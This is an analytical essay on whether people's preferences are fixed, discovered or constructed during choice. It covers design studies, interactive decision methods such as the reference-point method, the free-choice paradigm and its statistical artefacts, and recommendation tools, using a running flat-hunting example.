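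Dorst and Cross also report a finding that fits poorly with the emergence view. According to the information sheets, newspapers made up 40% of what was in the bins, passengers left more of them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine designers had the idea of collecting newspapers separately, as had all 21 students who did the same task in an earlier study. Each of the nine believed the idea was original. Since all 30 people arrived at the same new aim from the same information, the aim was probably implicit in that information, and a careful reader could have predicted it. The designers' paths mattered more for how they carried out the idea. Several added a newspaper holder to the bin, while one planned a rack for the end wall of each compartment.

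The study does not show that changing the goal helps, because no designer had to keep to a fixed brief. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, come a little closer to testing this by sorting the same nine people according to how they worked. Three "solution-driven" designers spent little time defining the problem and were prepared to reframe it to suit a solution they were developing. Three others, the "problem-driven" designers, concentrated on defining the task. On a scale from 1 to 10, the solution-driven designers averaged 5.9 for creativity and 4.6 overall, while the problem-driven designers averaged 5.1 and 5.2. With three people in each group, these differences mean little. The most and least creative of the nine designs both came from solution-driven designers.

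### Procedures that let the standard change

*Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* opens with March's account of a student who asked him whether the methods of decision theory might make people's decisions worse. March answered that the case for these methods rested on clients' willingness to pay for them and on theorems showing that they worked if the situation was correctly specified. A person who does not yet know what she wants cannot specify the situation correctly. An interactive preference model is meant for people like her, and it lets her standards change during the exchange instead of estimating one fixed utility function.

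Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, spent much of his career on such methods. He argued that an adviser and client build a model of the client's preferences together, and that the model is good if it helps the client think the decision through and defend it. It need not describe preferences the client already had. He therefore dropped the requirement that the client be able to rank every pair of options.

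In Roy's methods, one option outranks another if the attributes on which it is at least as good carry enough total weight, and it is not far worse on any single attribute. Suppose the flat-hunter and her adviser agree on weights of 0.4 for central, 0.3 for cheap and 0.3 for quiet. They require a total weight of at least 0.6, and decide that a flat cannot outrank another if it is more than four points behind on any attribute.

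| | Central | Cheap | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station flat | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Garden flat | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The station flat is ahead on attributes with a combined weight of 0.7, which would be enough to outrank the garden flat, but it is five points behind on quiet. The garden flat is ahead only on quiet, which has a weight of 0.3, so neither outranks the other. The additive formula would have put the station flat first, by 6.6 to 5.8. The adviser instead asks the flat-hunter whether a five-point gap in quiet is really unacceptable. She may never have considered this, and her answer becomes part of the model.

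Daniel Vanderpooten, who worked in the same tradition, distinguished two purposes for interactive procedures. A search-oriented procedure is for someone with a stable utility function that she cannot write down but can answer questions about. Her answers narrow the search, and if they are consistent, the procedure provably ends at or near her best option. The method of cutting away weights, described earlier, is search-oriented. A learning-oriented procedure lets a person contradict herself, return to an option she has turned down, and stop whenever she is satisfied. It cannot be guaranteed to find her best option, because there is no fixed standard for judging which option is best.

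### The reference-point method on five flats

Andrzej Wierzbicki proposed a widely used learning-oriented procedure, the reference-point method, around 1980. The person names a level she would like to reach on each objective, and these levels together are her reference point. The program then finds the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. With two objectives, levels r₁ and r₂, and an option that scores x₁ and x₂, the worst shortfall is

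max(r₁ − x₁, r₂ − x₂)

A negative number means the option does better than she asked for. If the objectives have different units, the program first divides each difference by the range of that objective. It also adds a small term to break ties, so it never shows an option when another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

Suppose that the flat-hunter can choose among five flats. She begins by asking for 5 on quiet and 9 on central.

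| Flat | Quiet | Central | Worst shortfall from (5, 9) | From (7, 7) | From (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| G | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| H | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| J | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| K | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The program shows her G, which is one point short on quiet. She stands in the bedroom, hears the trams and changes her request to 7 on each. A filter with these minimums would return nothing, because no flat reaches 7 on both. The program shows her H, which comes within a point of each. To see how much more quiet she could get, she asks for 9 on quiet and 5 on closeness to the centre. The program shows her J, which she finds too far from the centre. She goes back to H and stops searching.

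No set of additive weights would have led the program to recommend H. With a weight of w on quiet, H has a utility of 6, G has 9 − 5w and J has 4 + 5w. H beats G only if w is above 0.6 and beats J only if w is below 0.4. However carefully a modeller estimated her weights from her answers, the program would have recommended another flat.

This does not show that her preferences emerged. A fixed utility function of a different shape, such as one that rates a flat by its weaker score, would also put H first. Her changing requests are ambiguous too, because she may have asked for 9 on central only because she did not know how it would affect her sleep. The method is useful to her either way, so it does not show where her preferences came from. De Peuter and colleagues note that steering a program with reference points is easier than stating a goal in full, but gives the program less information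 about what the person wants.

### Criticising an example

Example critiquing lets the list of objectives grow during the search, whereas the reference-point method keeps it fixed. The program shows the user an option, and she says what is wrong with it. In the 1990s, Robin Burke, Kristian Hammond and their colleagues built RentMe, which helped people look for flats in Chicago this way. A user who half liked a flat could ask for a similar one that was cheaper or bigger.

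A person who sees only flats with the same fault may never notice it. Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu therefore proposed adding suggestions to the examples. A suggestion is an option that would become the best if the person cared about one thing beyond the preferences she has already stated. If she has mentioned only rent and the cheapest flats have no outdoor space, the program also shows her a slightly more expensive flat with a balcony. She may ignore it, or she may realise that she wants a balcony, in which case the program adds outdoor space to its model of her preferences. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu found that such suggestions prompted real users to state more preferences.

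They call these hidden preferences, as the discovery view would, but the procedure would be the same if the balcony had given the user the idea. The procedure is also limited because a program that works from a database can suggest only attributes that someone has recorded. If no listing mentions whether the neighbours know each other, the program cannot suggest a flat for that reason.

### Target emergence

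Fourati and colleagues have given the emergence view a general formulation. They call whatever settles what counts as success in a task the target, and write

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Here G is the target, H is everything that has happened in the exchange up to round t, and Φ is the process that turns this history into the next target. On the fixed view, G is the same in every round. They are interested in people who work with AI systems, and argue that if targets form during the work, people will have a part in some tasks however capable the systems become. The formula applies equally to a letting agent's client. It also applies when the person only accepts or rejects proposals, because the proposals alone may bring new considerations to her attention.

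They distinguish three ways a target can emerge. It is *revealed* if the person already had it but could not express it, like a researcher who knows what her paper contributes but finds the words only after several drafts. It is *refined* if a broad aim becomes more specific, as when she works out that "persuasive" means clear, rigorous and accessible. It is *constituted* if the exchange creates or replaces the standard. Their example is a designer who starts by wanting a minimalist look and, after exploring alternatives, decides to judge designs by how accessible they are.

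Showing that targets "emerge" in this broad sense does not show that people lacked them at the start, because a revealed target is consistent with the discovery view. Only constitution, and perhaps some cases of refinement, requires that people lacked them. The formula cannot establish this either, because Fourati and colleagues place no restrictions on Φ. Some version of Φ will therefore fit any behaviour, including that of a person whose target never changes.

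They are more specific about what researchers should look for. They imagine experts who make a chart of a scientific result with an AI assistant, while researchers track the standards by which each expert judges the drafts. Three observations would count in favour of emergence:

- The experts revise the stated criteria as well as the chart.
- They come to prefer drafts that they had earlier ranked lower.
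- Experts who begin with similar aims end with different ones after seeing different sequences of drafts.

Fourati and colleagues accept that none of these observations is enough alone, since unstable preferences, poor articulation or an ordinary change of mind could look the same. They think a systematic pattern of all three would be hard to explain if the target were fixed. Such a pattern would count against the strictest version of the fixed view. The third observation matters most for ruling out the view that people discover a fixed taste, because people who are learning a fixed taste also revise what they say and reverse earlier rankings.

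They also argue that nobody could skip the process by predicting where it will end, because small errors accumulate. In their simple model, the chance of predicting the whole path correctly falls exponentially with its length. An assistant that predicts each round correctly 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. But to be useful, an assistant needs to predict only the destination, and many paths may lead there. Anyone who had read the information sheets could have guessed that the train designers would want to separate the newspapers, without knowing the order in which the designers would read them.

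Even a correct prediction of what a user will come to want might not help. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would, after an hour of exploring options, want a cosy neighbourhood café. If the system shows her the café at once, she may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have led her to prefer it. Fourati and colleagues reply that if the system persuades her with a good explanation, the explanation has served the same purpose as those comparisons in less time.

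### A list of attributes that grows

CoPref, the model behind the simulated shoppers of Saracay and colleagues, is a more definite account of how the list of attributes grows. Let F be all the attributes on which the options differ. At turn t, the person has a view only on a smaller set, Sₜ. This set starts small, and the agent's messages add to it:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {attributes that the agent's message has unlocked}

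Attributes fall into three types, taken from the economics of information, and an attribute's type determines which messages unlock it. A question is enough to unlock a *search* attribute, such as price, because a person already has an answer. She can form a view on an *experience* attribute only after seeing examples, and she needs an explanation for a *credence* attribute, such as the difference between two technical fabrics. Examples and explanations also unlock search attributes, but questions unlock only search attributes.

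Suppose rent and size are search attributes for the flat-hunter, noise is an experience attribute, and the type of heating is a credence attribute.

| Turn | What the agent does | Attributes she has a view on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Rent |
| 1 | Asks about size, noise and heating | Rent, size |
| 2 | Shows her a flat on a main road and one on a courtyard | Rent, size, noise |
| 3 | Explains what different kinds of heating cost to run | Rent, size, noise, heating |

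At the end, she picks the flat that best matches her preferences on the attributes in her set. If two flats match equally well on rent and size and differ only in noise, she has no basis for choosing between them after turn 1, even if one would suit her far better. So she may choose the worse flat even if the agent has found the better one.

In the fashion version of the model, the simulated shoppers start with views on about four attributes on average and can end with views on about 37. Of these, about six need only a question, 21 need examples and nine need an explanation. An attribute's type can also vary from person to person. Among the 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, gender was the only attribute that fell into the same type for everyone. Just under half of the people had attributes of all three types.

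For simplicity, Saracay and colleagues assume that one suitable message is always enough to form a preference, and that a person never revises or forgets a preference once she has formed it. A person in this model can therefore gain a standard but cannot replace one with another, unlike the designer who gave up minimalism for accessibility.

### Whether a richer fixed utility function would do as well

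A defender of the fixed view can turn CoPref into an objection. Each shopper has a fixed target item, so only her awareness of what she wants changes. One can write any such search as

uₜ(x) = a₁(t)·w₁·x₁ + … + aₙ(t)·wₙ·xₙ

where the weights w never change, and each a switches from 0 to 1 when she first notices that attribute. If this formula can describe a person whose list of standards seems to grow, there may be no need to suppose that her standards emerged.

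The formula can explain why two searches end differently. Suppose her fixed weights are 0.3 for cheapness, 0.5 for quiet and 0.2 for friendly neighbours. The courtyard flat scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 on these, and the flat over the bakery scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9.

| What she has noticed | Courtyard flat | Bakery flat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quiet | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Cheap and neighbours | 0.21 | 0.36 |
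| All three | 0.61 | 0.51 |

She takes the courtyard flat if she sees the courtyard first and notices the quiet, but the bakery flat if she sees the bakery first and notices the neighbours. The order in which she sees them changes what she pays attention to, but no new goal has emerged.

The defender can also appeal to higher-order goals. The designer who was shocked by the train toilets may have wanted clean railways all his life, and applied that goal to toilets when he learned how they worked. The designer who switched from minimalism to accessibility may always have wanted to make things that people could use. From the first day of class, Callard's student wants to become someone who loves music.

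A possible reply comes from the last row of the table. If only awareness changes, the order in which people notice the same attributes should not affect how they rank the flats. To test this, someone could tell the bakery tenant about quiet and the courtyard tenant about neighbours, give each of them time to experience both, and ask them to rank the flats again. The formula predicts that both will now put the courtyard flat first. If their rankings still depend on which flat they saw first, the defender could say that the weights depend on the route, but this gives up the fixed view. She could also treat "the bakery flat, seen first" and "the bakery flat, seen later" as different options, but then no two searches ever involve the same options, so no behaviour could count as evidence against her view.

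The coffee-shop example does not provide such a test. A CoPref shopper has a fixed target, but she might also pass over her ideal item in the first minute because she does not yet know enough to recognise it. Lasting differences between routes would be better evidence, but they would not prove that anyone had gained a new standard, because people might have had all the standards from the start and constructed different weights for them.

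Higher-order goals are harder to test, because the vaguer a goal is, the more behaviour it fits. Wanting "a good home" does not determine whether the courtyard or the bakery is better. The objection succeeds if more thought and experience could lead the person to only one answer. If they could lead to several, the person began with a vague goal but no ranking, and a modeller who writes down a complete utility function afterwards is recording how the search turned out. Fourati and colleagues reply along these lines. They concede that hidden preferences may explain revealed targets, but hold that the objection is weaker for refined and constituted ones. However, they support this only with examples, and a defender of the objection can redescribe each one in terms of hidden preferences.

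A person whose standards form during a search is not necessarily irrational. The philosopher Brian Kim argues that if people construct their preferences for the problem at hand, instrumental rationality requires at least that their attitudes cohere relative to a particular goal, not that all their attitudes cohere at once. The flat-hunter could meet this requirement in both week one and week six, even though her goals had changed. It is less clear what would count as serving her well. Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, develops the economist James Buchanan's idea that preferences emerge in the process of choosing, and concludes that choice is above all an expression of autonomy, not a way of satisfying given preferences. On that view, an agent who accurately forecast her choice and found her the courtyard flat on the first day might still have deprived her of a chance to exercise her autonomy.

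A fixed function with unnoticed attributes is a sensible model when someone could have listed the attributes beforehand, and CoPref shows how to build one. An experienced letting agent, for example, knows most of what tenants come to care about, even if a particular tenant does not. This kind of model suits the train example less well, because nobody had listed the toilets as an attribute when the designer first thought of a hole in the floor.

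## Does choosing an option change how much people like it?

After a month in the courtyard flat, the flat-hunter may like it more than she did when she signed the lease. If she has simply found that she sleeps well there, she has learned from living in it, as we would expect on the discovery view. On the construction view, signing the lease could itself have made her like the flat more, even before she spent a night there. On the fixed and discovery views it could not, because signing a lease neither changes her taste nor tells her how she will sleep.

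### Rating, choosing and rating again

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the standard experiment on this question in 1956. Participants rate a set of things, such as posters or holiday destinations. They then choose between two they rated about equally, and later rate everything again. In dozens of studies over the next half-century, ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Researchers call the combined change the spread. If someone rates two flats at 6, chooses one, and later rates it at 7 and the other at 5, the spread is 2.

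Psychologists have two main explanations for why choosing an option could change how much people like it. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a person who has chosen between two flats feels uneasy about her decision because the rejected flat has good points and the chosen one has bad points. She relieves the unease by changing how much she likes each flat. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer what they like partly from what they see themselves do, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes.

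Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's taste changed. Ratings are noisy, so a person who gives two flats the same rating may still like one more, and her choice shows which. When she rates the flats again, her ratings will probably reflect that existing difference.

Suppose each person's liking for each of two flats is 5, 6 or 7, with equal chances, and never changes. When people rate a flat, their rating matches their true liking half the time, and is one point too high or one point too low a quarter of the time each. An experimenter picks the people who rated both flats 6 and asks them to choose one. Each person chooses the flat they like more, or tosses a coin if they like both equally.

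| True difference in liking | People out of 16 | Average lead of the chosen flat in the second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 1 point | 8 | 1 |
| 2 points | 2 | 2 |

The leads add up to 12 points across 16 people, an average of 0.75 each. Since the first ratings were equal, the experimenter reports a spread of 0.75, even though nobody's liking has changed.

Many experiments had a control group who rated everything twice without choosing, but when researchers compared the groups, they often left out people who had chosen the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the choosers. The remaining choosers were disproportionately people whose first ratings had been right, so they showed more spread than the control group for the same statistical reason.

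The same mistake can occur without a second rating. In one study, four-year-olds chose between two of three things they seemed to like equally, then between the one they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected one only 37% of the time. The researchers expected 50% if rejecting it had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less. Chen and Risen point out that 50% is the wrong benchmark. If a child prefers A to B, her full ranking must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and the third item, C, is above B in two of the three. A child with fixed tastes would therefore take B only about a third of the time.

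To correct for this, Chen and Risen had the control group rate the options twice before choosing. Their choice could not have caused any spread between the two ratings, because it came afterwards. In the example above, this group would also show a spread of 0.75. If choosing added 0.3, people who chose between the ratings would show a spread of 1.05, and the difference between the groups would be the true effect.

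In one experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first put seventh and ninth. The spread, meaning the chosen print's rise in the rankings plus the rejected print's fall, was 2.20 places when students chose between the two rankings and 1.75 when they chose afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance. These students made a dozen choices and knew that they would receive only one of the prints they chose. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would get the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). About four-fifths of the spread in the first experiment, and half of it in the second, would therefore have appeared even if choosing had no effect.

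Supporters of dissonance theory had also cited the finding that hard choices produce more spread than easy ones. But Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same pattern in simulated people whose tastes never changed. An easy choice adds little to what the first ratings already showed, so it produces little false spread.

### A mistake in the proof

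Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that fixed tastes and noisy ratings always produce a positive spread. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that the proof was wrong. The proof wrongly assumes that if a person's first ratings of two items differ by some amount, her second ratings will differ by the same amount on average. A large gap in the first ratings is often partly due to noise, so it tends to shrink in the second.

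This can happen in the example above. Take the people who rated one flat at 7 and the other at 5. Some rated the first flat too high, when their true liking for it is 6, and some rated the second too low, when their true liking for it is 6. On average, their true liking for the two flats differs by only 1.33 points. Nearly all of them choose the flat they rated higher, and its lead then falls. The average spread is −0.44, which would suggest that choosing a flat makes people like it less.

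Alós-Ferrer and Shi also proved that, under mild assumptions, the false spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal. They agree that Brehm's design is flawed, but argue that the older studies are still informative, because an artefact that can be positive or negative should have produced some negative results. This defence is fairly weak because, as they note, studies of dissonance usually offered pairs with similar ratings, and the false spread was positive for such pairs in their own simulations.

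Better designs have since shown that part of the effect is real. Izuma and Murayama combined the four suitable studies they found and estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), between what researchers usually call small and medium. They found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the estimate, but it could be slightly too high if some of the corrections were incomplete. Izuma and Murayama thought that one of the newer designs, which infers a choice between two items from choices against other items, reintroduced some of the artefact.

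### Gambles that nobody needs to think about

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used gambles for real money to test whether choosing an option changes how much people like it, and found no effect. They registered their plan in advance and recruited people in the UK online. Participants first made eight choices between a target gamble and an obviously better or worse version of it. For example, one target paid £4.70 with 32% probability and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants were offered a version with a top prize of £4.50 as the alternative, so they chose the target. Others were offered a version with a top prize of £4.90, so they rejected the target. The researchers could therefore randomly decide who would choose each target, without deceiving anyone.

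Participants then chose between each target and a new gamble that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing a gamble makes people like it more, those who had chosen the targets earlier should have picked them more often in this round. Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed 586 people, after excluding anyone who had picked an obviously worse gamble. Out of eight choices, people picked the targets 6.05 times on average if they had chosen them earlier, 6.02 times if they had rejected them, and 6.06 times if they had not seen them before.

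Four of the eight final choices were easy, which left little room for an effect. In the four harder ones, the earlier choice made a difference of two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers planned for 650 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but ended up with slightly fewer. They would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

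These results are compatible with the meta-analysis because they come from a different kind of choice. A choice is informative if it depends on a person's tastes, as a choice between two posters does. Choosing £4.70 over £4.50 at the same odds is uninformative, because anyone who likes money would do it. Informative choices cause the statistical problem in Brehm's design, so experimenters who want a clean test have good reason to avoid them. But an uninformative choice may also lack whatever changes people's tastes. The better gamble has no drawbacks to play down, the worse one has no attractions to give up, and the chooser learns nothing about herself by taking the better one. Alós-Ferrer and Granic treat choices that involve a trade-off as a separate question, and say that nobody has yet worked out how to study them properly in economic settings.

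This cannot be the whole explanation, because some uninformative choices do seem to affect ratings. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The screen showed only strings of nonsense, for two thousandths of a second. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to ones a computer had chosen for them. The evidence for this effect was only moderately strong. If the effect is real, it may depend on whether people believe that a choice came from their own taste, as Bem's theory suggests.

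The studies also measured preferences differently. Participants rated imaginary holidays, whereas the gamblers made further choices for money. A person can rate Greece half a point higher than before and still choose Portugal. The gambles also had exact prizes and probabilities, but participants given only the name of a place had to imagine much of what the holiday would be like.

The flat-hunter gave up a low rent to get a quiet bedroom, so her decision is more like the choices in the meta-analysis than the choices between gambles. The meta-analysis counts against the strictest version of the fixed view. Defenders of the discovery view can reply that a hard choice makes people think, and thinking about two flats can teach the flat-hunter something about her taste. In Chen and Risen's design, the control group gave their second ratings before they had compared the two items, so the design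 cannot separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the thinking that precedes it.

### Changes in value while people deliberate

In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in preference over a long series of choices. They reanalysed data from 30 people who had said what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. In a random utility model, the rest would count as error, but Zylberberg and colleagues suspected that the values themselves were changing.

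The researchers tried a simple rule in which, after each choice, the value of the chosen snack rises by δ and the value of the rejected snack falls by δ. The δ that best fitted each person's choices averaged $0.18, so two snacks that both started at $1.50 would be worth $1.68 and $1.32 after one choice. The updated values predicted people's choices better than their stated prices did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used these times to estimate δ.

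Chen and Risen's objection could also apply here. If the stated prices were inaccurate, later choices might simply reflect fixed values that the prices did not accurately measure. Zylberberg and colleagues checked this in two ways. Sixty of the pairs appeared twice, and people were less likely to choose the same snack both times if the two appearances were further apart. If values were fixed and errors independent, the gap would not matter. The researchers also applied their rule to the choices in reverse order. If values were fixed, the rule should fit equally well in either direction, but it fitted better in the original order. The reversal test gave the same result in a second experiment but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues think the alternation may explain the failure.

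People's values can change from one choice to the next without the choices causing the change. Someone who sees a packet of crisps may realise that she wants something salty. She chooses the crisps, and a few minutes later she chooses salted nuts for the same reason, not because she chose the crisps. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model in which choosing has no effect of its own. People in the model gather evidence about each snack until it favours one strongly enough, and when a snack comes up again, the evidence about it continues from where it left off. Fitting their rule to data simulated from this model still gave a positive δ for every participant. The $0.18 therefore measures how much values seem to change around the time of a choice, and choosing may not cause that change. Zylberberg and colleagues say that they cannot be certain whether the change comes before or after the decision.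 They also caution that the result may not apply to things whose value depends less on hunger than that of food.

In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) use a similar model to explain the spread in Brehm's design. In their example, a person gives a chocolate bar and an orange the same high rating because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide by taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, and she now rates the orange higher. Her liking changed before she chose, and there was no discomfort to relieve afterwards.

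They tested three versions of the model using ratings and choices of snacks from 457 people. One version used only each snack's overall value, another treated pleasure and nutrition separately, and the third also let people start considering one of these later than the other. People's spread averaged 0.08 for hard choices and −0.02 for easy ones. All three versions also produced more spread for hard choices, but their averages for those choices were far too high, at 0.31, 0.23 and 0.23. Only the two versions with separate attributes reproduced the known pattern of larger spread when each snack is better on a different attribute.

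The evidence does not establish Lee and Pezzulo's conclusion that their account can fully explain the spread without cognitive dissonance. The simplest version of their model produced the largest spread, and noise is the only possible source of spread in that version, so much of what the models produced may be an artefact similar to Chen and Risen's. Lee and Pezzulo also did not model how people give their second ratings. They calculated the spread from the evidence at the moment of choice and assumed that later ratings would resemble it. This may explain why their figures are too high, since they cite a finding that spread is greatest during deliberation and then partly fades. In a study by Simon and colleagues, students' ratings of jobs likewise shifted when they chose, and had mostly shifted back a week later.

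### Learning from one's own choices

In Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, each choice does change what a person wants. Their model gives her an ideal level p for each attribute and a weight w for how much attention she pays to it. An option appeals to her more the closer it is to her ideal:

appeal(x) = −γ·√(w₁·(x₁ − p₁)² + … + wₙ·(xₙ − pₙ)²)

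Here γ measures how closely her choices follow the appeal of the options. After each choice, the model adjusts her ideal levels and weights to make the same choice more likely next time, with larger adjustments if the choice had a low probability under the model. In Hornsby and Love's model, these adjustments represent changes in her preferences. A modeller who updates a distribution over weights also makes larger adjustments after surprising answers, but these only revise an estimate of the person's preferences.

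In one simulation, a person with no initial preference repeatedly chose between two types of product, comparable to beers that taste alike but have different branding. By chance, she chose one type slightly more often at first. This moved her ideal towards its branding, which made her more likely to choose it again. After 10,000 choices, she strongly preferred that type and paid attention mainly to the branding. Because she started exactly halfway between the two, she could as easily have come to prefer the other.

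The model also predicts that choosing an option will affect how much people like other things that share its features. In one of Hornsby and Love's experiments, about 970 people designed a toy robot, which then turned round to show two random patterns on its back. People tended to prefer the pattern found only on their robot to one that it shared with a second robot, and liked the pattern found only on the second robot least. However, participants saw the second robot frown, learned that it disliked their design, and had to reassure their own robot. They may have liked the second robot's pattern less for that reason rather than because they had rejected its features.

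In another experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether they liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposite, randomly assigned views on abortion, immigration or trade. Voters rated their own position from 1 to 100, with higher numbers further to the right. The median was 56 if their candidate held the right-wing view and 39 if he held the left-wing one. The difference was large among Republicans (82 against 49.5) but small among Democrats (40 against 31.5), where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

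Random assignment rules out Chen and Risen's artefact, because voters who liked cats could not know which view their candidate would reveal. It is less clear that people's opinions really changed, since they answered immediately and the question asked how far they agreed with "your candidate's" opinion. Some may have been showing loyalty to the man they had just voted for.

Hornsby and Love developed their model partly to explain a pattern in supermarket data on about 283,000 British shoppers. The more times in a row a shopper had bought a product, the less likely she was to try another. This pattern fits the idea that each purchase strengthens a shopper's preference for the product. It is hard to reconcile with Stigler and Becker's account of habit, in which shoppers have more reason to look around again as time passes.

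A falling rate of switching does not by itself show this. Suppose that half of all shoppers switch products on 50% of their trips and the other half on 10%, and that these rates never change. At first, 30% of shoppers switch. Among those who have bought the same product on three further trips, only 16% switch on the next, because most of them belong to the group that rarely switches. Brehm's design has the same selection problem, and an analyst would have to follow individual shoppers to rule it out. Shoppers also eat what they buy, so they may switch less because they have learned that they like it.

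### When each answer moves the weights

The updating method described earlier assumes that the flat-hunter's answers reveal her weights without affecting them. Suppose instead that her weight on quiet starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 whenever she accepts a quiet flat and falls by 0.1 whenever she rejects one, but never goes below 0.2 or above 0.8. The agent keeps showing her flats like A, which scored 9 for quiet and 3 for central. With a weight of 0.5, she is as likely to accept the first one as to reject it.

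If she accepts it, she has a 79% chance of reaching a weight of 0.8 before she reaches 0.2, compared with 21% if she rejects it. Two people who began with the same taste can therefore end up with very different tastes because of an effectively random choice. A modeller who assumes fixed weights will conclude that their tastes always differed.

The modeller will also be too confident, because she counts each answer as independent evidence when the later answers partly result from the first. Suppose the person choosing accepts six flats like A in a row. Starting from equal probabilities for weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a modeller who assumes fixed weights becomes 96% sure that the person's weight has been 0.8 all along. Six acceptances in a row would have had a probability of only 1.6% if the weight had stayed at 0.5, but the probability is 16% because each acceptance makes the next more likely.

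Her weight has in fact reached the estimated 0.8, so the estimate is a good guide to which flat she would accept next, but not to which flat would have suited her when she began or what she will want if the shift fades.

The modeller could allow for this by raising every candidate weight a little after an acceptance and lowering it after a rejection. The mixing step described earlier would not be enough, because it lets weights change but does not tie the changes to her answers. The size of the shift is hard to estimate from one person, however, because someone who began with a high weight and someone whose weight has risen will both accept a long run of quiet flats. They differ mainly in their first few answers, which are too few to provide much evidence.

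An experiment could separate the accounts by influencing people's choices at random without removing the trade-off. Participants would rate a set of flats, then consider two that they had rated about equally. A coin toss would decide which of the two got a small rent discount, enough to tip some people's decisions. Half of the participants would choose, and the rest would compare the flats for about as long but have to stop before deciding. Everyone would then rate both flats again at the original rents. The researchers would compare people by which flat had the discount, not by which one they chose. Because the coin toss is unrelated to people's tastes, Chen and Risen's artefact could not arise.

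| If this account is right | People who choose | People who only compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes are fixed, or people discover them by thinking | The discount has no lasting effect | The discount has no lasting effect |
| Liking changes after the choice | The discounted flat gains | The discount has no lasting effect |
| Liking changes during deliberation | The discounted flat gains | The discounted flat gains |

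If people discover a fixed taste by thinking, their ratings might change a lot, but the direction of the change would not depend on the coin. Another group could see the discount without comparing the flats, to test whether a lower rent alone makes a flat seem more attractive afterwards. Some people in the group that only compares will have decided privately before they are stopped, so it would help to stop them at different times.

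If choosing a flat shifts its lead over the other by 0.40 standard deviations, and 65% of people choose a flat when it has the discount but 35% when the other one does, the choosers' ratings would differ by 0.24 standard deviations between the two outcomes of the coin toss. The experiment would need only about 550 choosers for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Asking them to rate the flats again a week later would show whether the change lasted.

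## Does what people are shown decide what they come to want?

A letting agent decides which flats the flat-hunter sees, in what order, and which features the listings mention. On the view that preferences are fixed, the agent's choices can affect which flat she takes but not how she ranks the flats once she knows them all.

### Tools that ask about some attributes and not others

Some shopping sites use recommendation agents, tools that ask customers what they want in a product and then sort the products by how well they match. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* points out that many of these tools help buyers choose but also steer them on behalf of sellers.

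The marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested whether a recommendation agent can influence buyers just through the product attributes it includes. In a controlled shopping experiment, an attribute counted for more in people's purchases if the agent included it. The effect could also carry over into later choices people made without the agent.

Purchases alone would not show that people's weights had changed. A tool that asks about rent and size but not noise will put large, cheap flats at the top of the list. A tenant in a hurry who takes one of the first few will seem to care a lot about rent and size, even if her weights haven't changed. The later choices are better evidence because the tool was no longer sorting the options. They show that the effect can continue after people stop using the tool, but not that it would last through a year's tenancy.

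In *The Mere Search Effect*, Kim and Hedgcock (2025) report a related finding about attributes missing from product descriptions. Shoppers who searched for the missing information learned something, but also relied more on what they found. A tenant who has to email the agent about the heating might therefore give it more weight than one who reads the same facts in the listing.

The options people see first can also affect how they choose later. In the experiments in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, some people first chose an option that was clearly better than a decoy, while others chose the equivalent option from a pair with no decoy. When both groups later faced a set with an obvious compromise, those who had seen the decoy were less likely to choose the compromise. The decoy may have helped them learn which attribute they already preferred, or it may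 have created that preference.

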